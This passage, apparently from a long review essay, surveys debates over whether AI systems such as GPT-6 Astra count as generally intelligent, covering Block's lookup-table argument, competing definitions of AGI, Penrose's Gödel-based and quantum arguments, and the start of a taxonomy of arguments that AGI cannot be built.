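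The machine would pass the Turing test, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, somebody on the team thought of it. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at the same time by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. The man plays brilliant moves, but the grandmasters thought of them. Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

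This is a good argument against anyone who *defines* intelligence as good performance, because a definition has to hold in imaginary cases too. It doesn't follow that good performance is weak evidence in real ones, and here the size of the table matters. Block considers an estimate, which he calls arbitrary, of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, with 100 sentences in an hour. That makes

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

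conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. A model with 10 trillion parameters of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. It couldn't store even one bit for each possible opening sentence, let alone a reply, so whatever it does to answer sensibly, it isn't consulting a list of this kind.

Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible. That is enough to refute a definition, but Chen and colleagues also make an inference about real systems, and a machine that nobody could build does little to weaken that inference. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics who pressed the lookup-table objection at Daily Nous, wrote that language models prove an unintelligent system with mostly good outputs can fit inside the universe after all. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

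Block's remark about the pun suggests a better way to apply his argument. If a model merely echoes people, somebody must have had each of its good ideas first. Rowling had written the pages of Harry Potter that models reproduced, but nobody had thought that the exponent of matrix multiplication was 9/4. Block wrote that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, even though people had built it.

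Block also described a machine that is harder to rule out on grounds of size. It works out what you would type by calculating the movements of every particle in your body. Block thought this machine wasn't intelligent either, but the intuition is much weaker here. If it wrote a new and convincing philosophy paper, many people would say that some philosophy had been done somewhere in the process. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami doubts even the original example. He argues that the table's linguistic behavior, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

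### What a system's origin tells us

Maudlin's other argument uses an everyday example instead of an impossible machine. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If she learned that many people were making convincing fake apples, a glance would no longer be enough. Engineers have trained language models to write as people do, so human-sounding text is weaker evidence of intelligence when it comes from a model. Taking this into account isn't prejudice. Salvaggio (2026) similarly argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that using the same tests to build and evaluate a system is circular.

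Probability theory makes it clear how far this goes. For any piece of evidence E,

odds after E = odds before E × P(E if intelligent) ÷ P(E if not intelligent).

A system trained on a vast number of letters would probably write a touching letter of condolence whether or not it was intelligent, so the letter is almost no evidence either way. But a system has nothing to imitate when it produces a proof that nobody had found before, so an unintelligent system should be much less likely than an intelligent one to produce it. Salvaggio accepts something like this for programming, saying that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes.

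Maudlin doesn't think performance is enough. Another reader asked whether any output, however good, could persuade him that a system quite unlike a human was intelligent, and he said no. He thinks we call others intelligent because we have reason to believe that they produce their behavior in much the same way as we do. Whether a model does so is a reasonable question, and research on what happens inside models bears on it directly. So far the results are mixed. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude first identified the state as Texas and then the capital as Austin, as a person might, but it adds two numbers in a way that isn't taught in schools. Maudlin doesn't specify how similar the processes must be. Block, who also thinks that inner processes matter, warned against requiring too much similarity. He thought it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent just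 because their minds worked differently.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat both minds and models as black boxes, when only minds are. He argues that nobody fully understands how people produce intelligent behavior, whereas engineers built language models and know that they work by "statistical optimization of token prediction". In his view, this mechanism already explains what models do, so there is no need to add intelligence to the explanation. He would change his mind if a system did something that its known mechanism couldn't fully account for.

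There is an asymmetry here, because people based the concept of intelligence on themselves. But "token prediction" describes what a model was trained to do, not how it does it, which researchers can still trace only in part. Nothing could pass the test Vannacci proposes, because everything a computer does follows from its mechanism, and the same is presumably true of a brain. If neuroscientists could explain every word a person said by the firing of her neurons, they would understand how her intelligence worked, but they wouldn't have shown that she was unintelligent.

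### Benchmarks and flexible competence

The computational social scientists Quattrociocchi and Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about deep learning, replied to the comment in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their letter to *Nature*. They argue that success on benchmarks isn't the flexible competence that "general intelligence" used to mean. Developers can train a model on material that resembles the tests, and it may then do badly on real work that differs only slightly from the tests.

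They also give an example of similar answers with different reasons behind them. In a 2025 study, people and models judged how reliable various news sources were, and their verdicts often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models gave confident verdicts. This finding helps predict when people and models will differ, which someone who saw only the easy cases would miss.

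Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in ten years, which they find hard to reconcile with general intelligence. But factories took decades to get much out of electric motors, so a slow start doesn't prove that a technology doesn't work. They also play down AI's mathematical results as quick recombination of known techniques on fairly obscure problems. That was fair for many results in early 2026, but it doesn't fit the Riemann hypothesis.

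Their complaint about uneven competence has held up better. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists scores for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Astra scored 97.6% on very hard mathematics problems, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which test practical computer work. These are all benchmarks, so they don't measure how well Astra does work that nobody has turned into a test.

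### Real and simulated intelligence

The philosopher Edward Feser holds that no score could settle whether a system is intelligent. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) first argues that the comment's definition of intelligence by "cognitive" tasks is circular if those are the tasks that require intelligence. He also considers the definition too broad, because a mere simulation of intelligence would meet it, just as pyrite meets the definition of gold as "a yellowish metal". He defines intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one to another.

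The charge of circularity seems right, but it may not matter much. Biologists learned a great deal about living things by starting from clear cases, without an agreed definition of life.

Feser's main argument is an analogy with stage magic. We know that a conjuror's show isn't real magic, however astonishing it is, because it relies on sleight of hand and illusion. In the same way, he thinks, we know that AI only simulates intelligence, because its methods respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning. On this view, a better program only makes the simulation more convincing. He therefore rejects the idea of asking which explanation best fits the evidence.

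But a magician's audience is wrong about what happened, since the woman was never sawn in half. When the proof checker Lean verifies a model's proof, the theorem has been proved. A simulated storm gets nothing wet, but a simulated addition gives a real sum, so Feser needs a reason to think that intelligence is more like the storm. He relies on Searle's claim that manipulating symbols can never amount to understanding meaning. His case is therefore about as strong as Searle's Chinese room argument, and the comparison with magic adds little.

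### Definitions of intelligence and AGI

Much of this depends on what the word means, and researchers have tried to make it precise. In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected dozens of definitions and boiled them down to the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols, the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every computable environment μ. V is the total reward that the agent can expect there, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Nobody can calculate K in general, so nobody can work out an exact score, and the formula doesn't say how high a score an AGI would need.

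Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite this as the demanding original standard that others have weakened. It is broader than any benchmark. But it counts only the rewards an agent gets, not how it gets them, so a team with unlimited time could write a lookup table that scores very well. It therefore doesn't support their other complaint, that behavior alone is a poor guide to intelligence.

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, proposed a different measure in 2019. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Very roughly, it is

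skill gained × novelty of the tasks ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience).

The lookup table scores almost nothing, because its programmers put in every answer beforehand and no task is new to it. Chollet would also reject the reply about the chess master. If one player takes a year to reach a certain strength and another takes ten, they are equally good at chess, but most people would call the faster learner more gifted. A language model's score depends on whether its training on trillions of words counts as experience. If only its time on the new task counts, it may learn faster than a person.

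A third approach borrows from human intelligence testing, which, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out, AI researchers had largely ignored. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) say that an AGI must have mental abilities at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human cognition and score each out of 10. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 4 points for vision, and none for storing new long-term memories. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gave scores for only these two models.

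The list is more useful as a profile of strengths and weaknesses than as a definition of intelligence. Henry Molaison, who could form almost no new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953, still had an above-average IQ. He would have lost most of the 10 points for memory storage, and a deaf person would lose most of the points for hearing. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also doesn't state whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted.

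### One model, several verdicts

GPT-6 Astra shows how much depends on the choice of definition. When OpenAI released it on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Jensen Huang of Nvidia agreed a few days later.

| Standard | Does GPT-6 Astra meet it? | Reason |
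|---|---|---|
| Breadth and depth comparable to a person's (Chen and colleagues) | Yes | They thought earlier, weaker models already did |
| Achieving goals in all environments (Legg and Hutter) | No verdict | The score has no threshold, and nobody can compute it |
| Learning new skills efficiently (Chollet) | In part | It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, but these are all small video games |
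| All ten abilities of an educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Probably not | It has no published score, and GPT-5 got no points for memory storage |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Not shown | Its scores on practical computer work are middling |
| Grasping concepts rather than simulating this (Feser) | No | No test result could change the verdict |

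The entry for Hendrycks and colleagues is the least certain. Chatbots can now save notes about a user and look them up later, but Hendrycks and colleagues see such methods as workarounds for a missing ability.

OpenAI has also defined AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans, and smarter at what. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), she says that no definition is stable enough to support the claim about Astra. In the same article, the computer scientist Toby Walsh says he is confident that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra can't. He is probably right, since a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, failed a few of the easy questions in Google's test nearly every time. But these failures refute the claim that Astra is AGI only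 if an AGI has to match people at everything, and the comment in *Nature* sets the standard at "almost all" tasks.

### Moving the goalposts

Each side accuses the other of changing the standard to suit itself, and both have a point. Skeptics have raised the standard. The Turing test was the best-known measure of machine intelligence for decades, but few skeptics changed their minds when a model passed it. Nobody had thought of applying some of the new conditions before. A reader at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) suggested comparing a machine only with a person who uses the same amount of energy and space. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a system in a data center would fail no matter how well it thought.

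Companies and enthusiasts have lowered the standard. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work, and for years a contract with Microsoft depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that by the time of Astra's release the contract no longer depended on this, and Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also called it one.

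The low standard predates recent models. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* argued in October 2023 that the models of that time were AGI because they were general, just as ENIAC was a general-purpose computer in 1945 despite being slow and unreliable. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4, the best of those models, 27 points out of 100.

It can be right to change a test. Chess turned out to be a poor test of general intelligence, because programs that played it superbly could do nothing else. Dropping a test is more suspicious if the critic can't say what was wrong with it, or if many people would fail the replacement. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43% on the third version of the ARC-AGI tests. Later that year, Astra's best score on that version was near-perfect, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, said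 this didn't make it AGI. The foundation wasn't moving the goalposts, because it had never offered the test as proof of AGI.

### Words and predictions

The philosopher David Chalmers suggests finding out how much of a dispute is about a word by banning the word and seeing what people still disagree about. Without "intelligent", much of the disagreement in the *Nature* exchange disappears. Chen and colleagues accept that models don't set their own goals, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues criticize models for this. They differ only on whether a system without goals of its own can count as generally intelligent.

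The term "human-level" is even harder to apply. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post about the comment, calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the question in the comment's title is yes in one sense and no in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that AI advances along a single scale, approaching the human level and then passing it. They expect AI to be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, in combinations unfamiliar in people.

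Calling a system intelligent still affects what people expect of it. Someone who hears that a new colleague is intelligent will expect her to manage most ordinary tasks and will trust her accordingly. The same expectation can be badly wrong about a model, which is a reason to list what the model can do instead of just calling it AGI.

Other disagreements would remain after the ban. Maudlin's is about what goes on inside the system, which researchers can investigate. Feser questions whether a machine could ever grasp meaning. He regards this as a matter of fact, but it is hard to see what a model could do that would count as evidence against him. In the comments on his post, one reader asked whether he thought there was any specific behavior computers would never be capable of. Another replied that the question missed the point, since a machine could never understand what it was doing, however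 impressive it seemed.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus predict that models will keep failing when real work departs from what developers prepared them for, and will keep giving confident answers when the evidence is thin. If Chen and colleagues are right about the models' breadth and depth, such failures should be no more of an obstacle than human error is. Marcus has also agreed in advance on what would count against his view. He and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten very different tasks for a bet on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027, including following the plot of a new film and writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. They agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence that the "general" in AGI was deserved.

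## Does intelligence require consciousness or something beyond computation?

Roger Penrose thinks "artificial intelligence" is the wrong name for what computers do, because intelligence requires understanding, understanding requires consciousness, and no computation can produce consciousness. He told Times Higher Education that some future science might let engineers build a "genuinely intelligent" device, which might not even be biological, but that it would have to do something other than compute.

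### Three premises

One can reject any of these premises and keep the other two. People who define intelligence by the problems a system can solve deny that it requires understanding in Penrose's sense. Those who think understanding means drawing the right conclusions deny that it requires consciousness. Computational functionalists hold that the right organization of information processing is enough for consciousness, so they deny the last premise.

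Penrose treats mind, consciousness, thinking and intelligence largely as synonyms, according to Plus Magazine's review of his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*. In 1989 he called the ability to "divine (or intuit) truth from falsity" the hallmark of consciousness, in a passage that the neuroscientist John Eccles quoted in a commentary. Kaku says chatbots lack this ability, but he doesn't connect it with consciousness.

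In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) separates three questions: what it takes to simulate a brain's physical activity, what it takes to produce awareness, and what it takes to explain awareness. Searle thought that a computer could simulate a brain and still be aware of nothing. Penrose makes the stronger claim that a computer couldn't even simulate everything a conscious brain does, so its lack of consciousness should eventually show in its behavior.

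### The argument from Gödel's theorem

His main reason comes from mathematical logic. A formal system is a set of axioms with exact rules for deriving statements from them, so a computer can list everything the system proves. Peano arithmetic, for example, is a formal system for the whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that for any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, there is a true sentence about numbers, G(F), that F cannot prove.

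Gödel used a code that assigns numbers to formulas and proofs, so that G(F) amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved G(F), it could also prove that such a proof exists, which contradicts G(F), so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore doesn't prove G(F), which makes G(F) true. Gödel also showed that a consistent F can't prove its own consistency, though a stronger system often can prove that F is consistent. Koellner (2018) explains in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* that the next system up from Peano arithmetic proves the consistency of Peano arithmetic, but not its own.

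The Oxford philosopher John Lucas turned this into an argument about minds, and Penrose revived it in 1989.

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all the mathematics I can prove.
2. If F is consistent, it cannot prove G(F).
3. I can see that G(F) is true.
4. So I can do something that F cannot, and F does not capture my ability after all.

Adding G(F) to the axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged system has a new Gödel sentence. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) compares the dispute to a game in which the defender of machines names a particular machine and Lucas then finds a truth it can't produce. A single difference would prove that the mind isn't that machine, so Lucas didn't need to show that minds are better than machines at anything important.

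### Knowing that a system is consistent

The weak point is step 3. Gödel proved that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that G(F) is true, a person has to know that F is consistent, and Lucas admitted that there is no absolute proof of this. Carefully inspecting the axioms isn't always enough. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, accepted the axioms of his own system as true, but Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902.

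People can also come to believe that a system is consistent by using it for decades without finding a contradiction, but a machine could adopt that belief for the same reason. Lucas replied that any definite rule for adopting beliefs creates a larger system with its own Gödel sentence. He was right, but someone would then have to know that the larger system was consistent, which is harder still.

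Human reasoning may be inconsistent. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent F would prove G(F), and Gödel's theorem would no longer separate people from machines. Lucas thought that people's inconsistencies were "mistakes rather than set policies", because people usually correct them when they notice them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* cites a counterexample from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-color theorem in 1879, and nobody showed that it was wrong until 1890. Replying to nine critics, Penrose (1996) accepted that mathematicians make mistakes, but said that the mistakes are correctable and that his argument is about what mathematicians can grasp in principle.

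But computers can also make and correct mistakes. The chips that run a language model follow exact rules, yet the model makes false statements and can sometimes find the error when it checks its work. A person's brain could likewise follow fixed rules even if the person's statements don't form a consistent system.

### Knowing which system one is

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf objected in 1967 that even someone whose reasoning was perfectly consistent might not be able to tell which system she was. A system that captured all her mathematical ability might be as complicated as her brain, and she would need to understand it very well to write down its Gödel sentence.

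Penrose argued that she could check the system by seeing that each axiom was true and each rule valid. Chalmers objects that F might instead resemble a huge network that takes in a statement and eventually outputs yes or no. Logicians can convert such a network into axioms and rules, but the rules might be as hard to judge as the network. Neuroscientists could perhaps tell her which system she was, but she would then be using information from outside F. Chalmers points out that F could also recognize its own Gödel sentence with outside help, so there would be no contradiction.

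Gödel himself concluded, more cautiously, that either no machine can match the mathematical output of an ideal human mind, or there are mathematical truths that such a mind can never prove. He believed the first alternative but didn't claim to have proved it. Koellner shows that Gödel's either-or statement follows from explicit assumptions about proof and truth, but that those assumptions are not enough to prove the first alternative.

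The same kind of sentence can be written about a person. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", which everyone except Lucas can consistently assert.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove a narrower result of this kind. Suppose an AI system judges whether programs will eventually stop, and it may answer "don't know" but is never wrong. Someone writes a program that runs the system on the program's own code. If the system answers that the program will stop, the program loops forever; otherwise, it stops. The system can't answer that the program will stop, because that answer would be false. So the program stops, and anyone who trusts the system never to be wrong can prove this, although the system itself can't give that answer.

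In Panigrahy and Sharan's argument, a person's advantage over an AI system comes from judging it from outside, which a second computer could also do. They don't claim that people can do something no computer can. If a person who was never wrong took the AI system's place, a friend who trusted her could prove what she couldn't say.

### Penrose's second argument

In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose gave a new version that he thought most critics had overlooked. Chalmers simplifies it roughly as follows.

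1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that F captures my powers of reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So, if I am F, F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the statement "I am F" added.
3. A sound system is consistent, so G(F′) is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove G(F′).
5. But I have just proved it using only my own reasoning and the statement "I am F", which is all that F′ contains. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

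This version is better because nobody has to examine F and recognize that it is sound. Chalmers thinks the mistake is in step 2, where I claim to know that I am sound. Consider the sentence "I do not believe this sentence." If I believed it, it would be false. If I also know that I never believe anything false, I can conclude that I don't believe it. But then I have concluded that the sentence is true, so I do believe it, which is a contradiction. This argument doesn't depend on computation, so a non-computational mind would run into the same contradiction. Chalmers concludes that people may be sound but can't know it with certainty.

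Penrose replied that his argument requires a system to be sound only about statements that a particular computation never stops. The sentence that leads to the contradiction isn't one of these, so he thought a system could trust itself about statements of this kind without contradiction.

Logicians who tried to state Penrose's argument precisely have mostly found that it doesn't work. Shapiro's *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument* finds that it seems to need an unrestricted notion of truth, which makes its premises inconsistent. Stern's *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* shows that no consistent theory can express it straightforwardly. Stern does find a theory in which Penrose's overall strategy succeeds, but only because of a feature he calls pathological. Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018) shows that the argument is invalid in the system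 he considers natural for it, and that neither of Gödel's two alternatives can be proved or refuted there. These criticisms show that these arguments from Gödel's theorems fail to establish that the mind isn't a computer, but they don't establish that it is one.

A more recent objection to the Lucas-Penrose argument matters less than the older ones. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, argues that the usual formula for consistency demands more than mathematicians originally meant by the word. He describes a procedure that takes any particular derivation and constructs a proof, within Peano arithmetic, that it doesn't end in a contradiction. Peano arithmetic can also verify that the procedure always works. Artemov says that this dismantles the Lucas-Penrose argument, but it only weakens the idea that a machine can't examine its own consistency. F still can't prove G(F), and Lucas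 needed only one sentence that F can't prove.

### The chess position

Penrose also uses an example from chess, a position that the newly founded Penrose Institute published in March 2017. White has only a king and four pawns, while Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and some pawns. White can draw despite this disadvantage by keeping the king on light squares, because Black's queen and rooks are stuck behind pawns and all three bishops move on dark squares. Human players tend to see this fairly quickly. According to Chess.com's *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?*, the program Stockfish 8 still scored the position at −28 after five minutes, as if Black were ahead by about three queens.

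Penrose concluded that chess programs don't understand the position. But a program that evaluates a position wrongly can still make good moves. Penrose himself says that the programs "played correctly and achieved a draw", in an explanation quoted in Futility Closet's *Black and White* (2020).

A programmer could also easily write a program that recognizes the draw. As long as White moves only the king and keeps it on light squares, the only other pieces that can move are the three bishops. That leaves at most 158,720 arrangements, which an ordinary computer could check very quickly. Stockfish doesn't do this because its programmers designed it for ordinary games, where such positions are rare. In 2023 Tom Zahavy and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a team of versions of the chess program AlphaZero to play in different styles. The team solved twice as many difficult puzzles as AlphaZero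 alone, including Penrose's positions.

Panigrahy and Sharan wrote in 2025 that many advanced chess programs still misjudged some positions that experts find fairly easy, probably because the programs are so specialized. Friedel (2017), in *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness?*, found the logic behind the experiment "not compelling". He seems to be right, because a program's failure shows a weakness in its method that another program may not share.

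### What computer proofs show

Language models have now proved famous conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but these proofs can't refute the argument from Gödel's theorem. When Lean accepts a proof, it confirms that a theorem follows within a particular formal system, and that system still has a Gödel sentence it can't prove. But mathematicians, too, could in principle derive almost everything they have proved from a single formal system, the standard axioms of set theory, and nobody has found a problem that people can solve and no computer could. If people do have the special ability Penrose describes, it has made no visible difference to their mathematics.

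The proofs are stronger evidence against some of his other claims. In 1996 he thought it very unlikely that either evolution or AI researchers could produce an algorithm equal to human mathematical understanding. Our ancestors had no use for advanced mathematics, so he suggested that evolution had favored a general, non-computational ability to understand. No current model is known to match everything mathematicians could grasp in principle. But training has produced a lot of mathematical ability that nobody programmed directly, so such an algorithm now seems much less far-fetched.

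Penrose wrote that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could manage "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue", which chatbots now produce every day. He also expected that sensitive enough questioning would usually expose a computer that lacked understanding. That prediction has held up better, since the best models still get some simple questions about pictures wrong.

He could still say that a model doesn't understand what its proofs mean. But his argument was supposed to establish a difference in ability, and this lack of understanding isn't one if it never affects what the model can do.

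### Quantum gravity and microtubules

If Penrose is right, consciousness must depend on physics that no computer can simulate. He accepts that computers can simulate most known physics very precisely. In an abstract for a 2019 talk, *AI, Consciousness, Computation, and Physical Law*, he gives the example of colliding black holes, where LIGO detected gravitational waves that matched the calculations. He looks for an exception in quantum measurement.

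A quantum object can be in a combination of states, such as being in two places at once, but people only observe one of them. Penrose thinks gravity makes the combination collapse into a single state, in a way that no computation can reproduce. He admits that there is no theory describing this process yet. On his view, each collapse comes with a moment of "proto-consciousness", and a conscious experience consists of vast numbers of these moments, organized in the right way. The anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff suggested that these collapses happen in microtubules, tiny protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. Penrose and Hameroff call their theory of consciousness orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch-OR.

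The evidence for Orch-OR is weak. Most scientists think the brain is too warm and wet for the quantum states the theory requires. Nautilus' *Roger Penrose On Why Consciousness Does Not Compute* (2017) reports a calculation by the physicist Max Tegmark that quantum effects in microtubules would break down within 10⁻¹³ seconds. A nerve impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second, ten billion times longer. Penrose and Hameroff dispute this, and they saw vibrations that scientists in Japan detected in microtubules in 2013 as support for their theory.

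Later experiments haven't settled the matter. In 2020 physicists working under Italy's Gran Sasso mountain looked for the faint radiation that the simplest model of gravitational collapse predicts, and didn't find it. Penrose's own version doesn't predict this radiation, so the result doesn't rule it out. In 2024 researchers at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that stabilizes microtubules, and the rats took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anesthetic. This suggests that microtubules play some part in anesthesia, but not that quantum effects do. Even quantum effects in the brain wouldn't be enough to prove Penrose right, because his theory also requires a kind of collapse that no computer can simulate, and nobody has observed one.

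Chalmers raises a problem that no such experiment would solve. Penrose finds it hard to see why a computation should produce an inner life, but it is just as hard to see why a quantum event in a protein tube should produce one.

### Does nature compute in zeros and ones?

Kaku also looks to quantum physics. He thinks quantum computers will do better than today's machines because nature computes with electron waves, not zeros and ones. But Penrose thinks a quantum computer would still only be computing. He told Nautilus that the brain must take advantage of the place where quantum mechanics "goes wrong".

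A computer doesn't have to work like the thing it simulates, so it can represent the wave-like behavior of electrons with zeros and ones, just as weather forecasters represent wind. An ordinary computer can also simulate a quantum one. The state of a quantum computer with n qubits, the quantum version of bits, can be written as a list of 2ⁿ numbers, and each step of its calculation changes the list by a known rule. The table shows how much memory the list takes at 16 bytes per number.

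| Qubits | Numbers in the list | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 1 billion | 17 gigabytes |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | 18 million gigabytes |
| 300 | about 10⁹⁰ | more than the universe could hold |

A laptop could handle the first case, and nothing could handle the last. So a quantum computer's advantage is speed, not a wider range of computable functions. That advantage would matter for AI only if thinking depended on large quantum calculations. Tegmark's estimate suggests that human thinking doesn't, and language models have acquired their abilities on ordinary digital chips.

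A better version of Kaku's point concerns continuous quantities. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards that some equations used to describe continuous systems have solutions no digital computer can calculate. Nobody knows whether the brain uses anything like this, but it seems unlikely, because neurons are noisy and the noise would drown out any difference in the hundredth decimal place.

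Chaotic systems raise a similar worry, since a tiny rounding error can soon make a simulation diverge from the original. But a tiny disturbance would also change what a real brain did next. A machine can be intelligent without predicting a particular person's next thought.

### Intelligence without consciousness

Many researchers doubt that computers can be conscious but don't conclude that they can't be intelligent. Campero and colleagues classify 14 objections to consciousness in digital computers. Only three, including the one from Gödel's theorem, concern what a computer can do, while the other 11 concern how it works or what it is made of. A person could accept all 11 and still expect computers to match people at every intellectual task.

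The clearest example is integrated information theory, which holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a unified whole, measured by a quantity called Φ. Φ is zero in a purely feed-forward network, where signals travel in only one direction. Yet for any network with loops, there is a feed-forward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. If the theory is right, an unconscious system could match any behavior of a conscious one. The feed-forward network might have to be enormous, like Block's lookup table, so such a system, though possible, may not be practical.

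Some evidence comes from people too. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex can point to objects that they say they can't see, a condition called blindsight. The mathematician Henri Poincaré described how the solution to a problem came to him as he stepped onto a bus, when he wasn't thinking about mathematics. Some of the work had apparently gone on outside his awareness. But Poincaré and these patients were conscious, so their cases can't show that a system could do these things without any consciousness.

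Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wanted to drop the question. He called "consciousness" a "suitcase word" and proposed replacing it with 20 or 30 separate mental processes, such as reflection and making decisions. Scientists could then study each process in a machine without first agreeing on whether the machine felt anything. This may be a good way to study intelligence, but it doesn't settle whether the machine can suffer.

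The recent proofs are hard to reconcile with Penrose's view. If the models that produced them are conscious, as Geoffrey Hinton believes current AI is, then computation can produce consciousness. Otherwise, something without consciousness has proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Penrose would have to deny that the proof required intelligence, which few people would do if a human mathematician had found it.

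## Are there good reasons to think that AGI will not be reached?

If Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem worked, no ordinary computer could ever reach AGI. Most people who doubt that AGI is coming make weaker claims. Some accept that an intelligent computer is possible in principle but think nobody could build one in practice. Others think only that language models won't reach AGI.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts such arguments by the obstacle they point to.

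| Alleged obstacle | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | No computer could use language as people do, even with unlimited time | Penrose's argument |
| Intractable | A computer could do it, but not in any realistic amount of time | The philosopher Jerry Fodor's worry that a mind must work out which of its countless beliefs a new fact affects |
| Unlearnable | A machine could do it, but couldn't learn it from a feasible amount of data | Yann LeCun's claim that language models lack world models |
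| Beyond the model's capacity | This type of network can't represent what it would need | The comparison of language models with tables of word sequences |
| Category error | Using language isn't computation at all | The claim that form alone can never lead to meaning |

Guerzhoy finds that many of the arguments are about learning, even when they seem to be about something deeper. For example, a large enough network could represent a model of the world, so LeCun's complaint is about whether training on text would produce one. What a system can learn depends on its data and training, and developers keep changing both.

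### A proof that nobody can build AGI

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, say they have proved that building a system with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. They grant that cognition is a form of computation, so they don't deny that an intelligent computer is possible in principle. Their claim is that learning human behavior from data would take an astronomical amount of time and data, and that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy".

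They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She has error-free examples of what people do in different situations, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Each situation s is a string of n bits. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that has a reasonable chance of satisfying

P(A(s) is in B_s) ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n).

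Here B is the set of all possible behaviors, and B_s contains those that a person might show in situation s. The right-hand side is what random guessing would achieve, plus a small margin ε(n), which only has to be at least 1/n^d for some fixed d. If situations are 100 bits long, half of all behaviors are acceptable, and d is 2, then a program that gets 50.01% of situations right is good enough.

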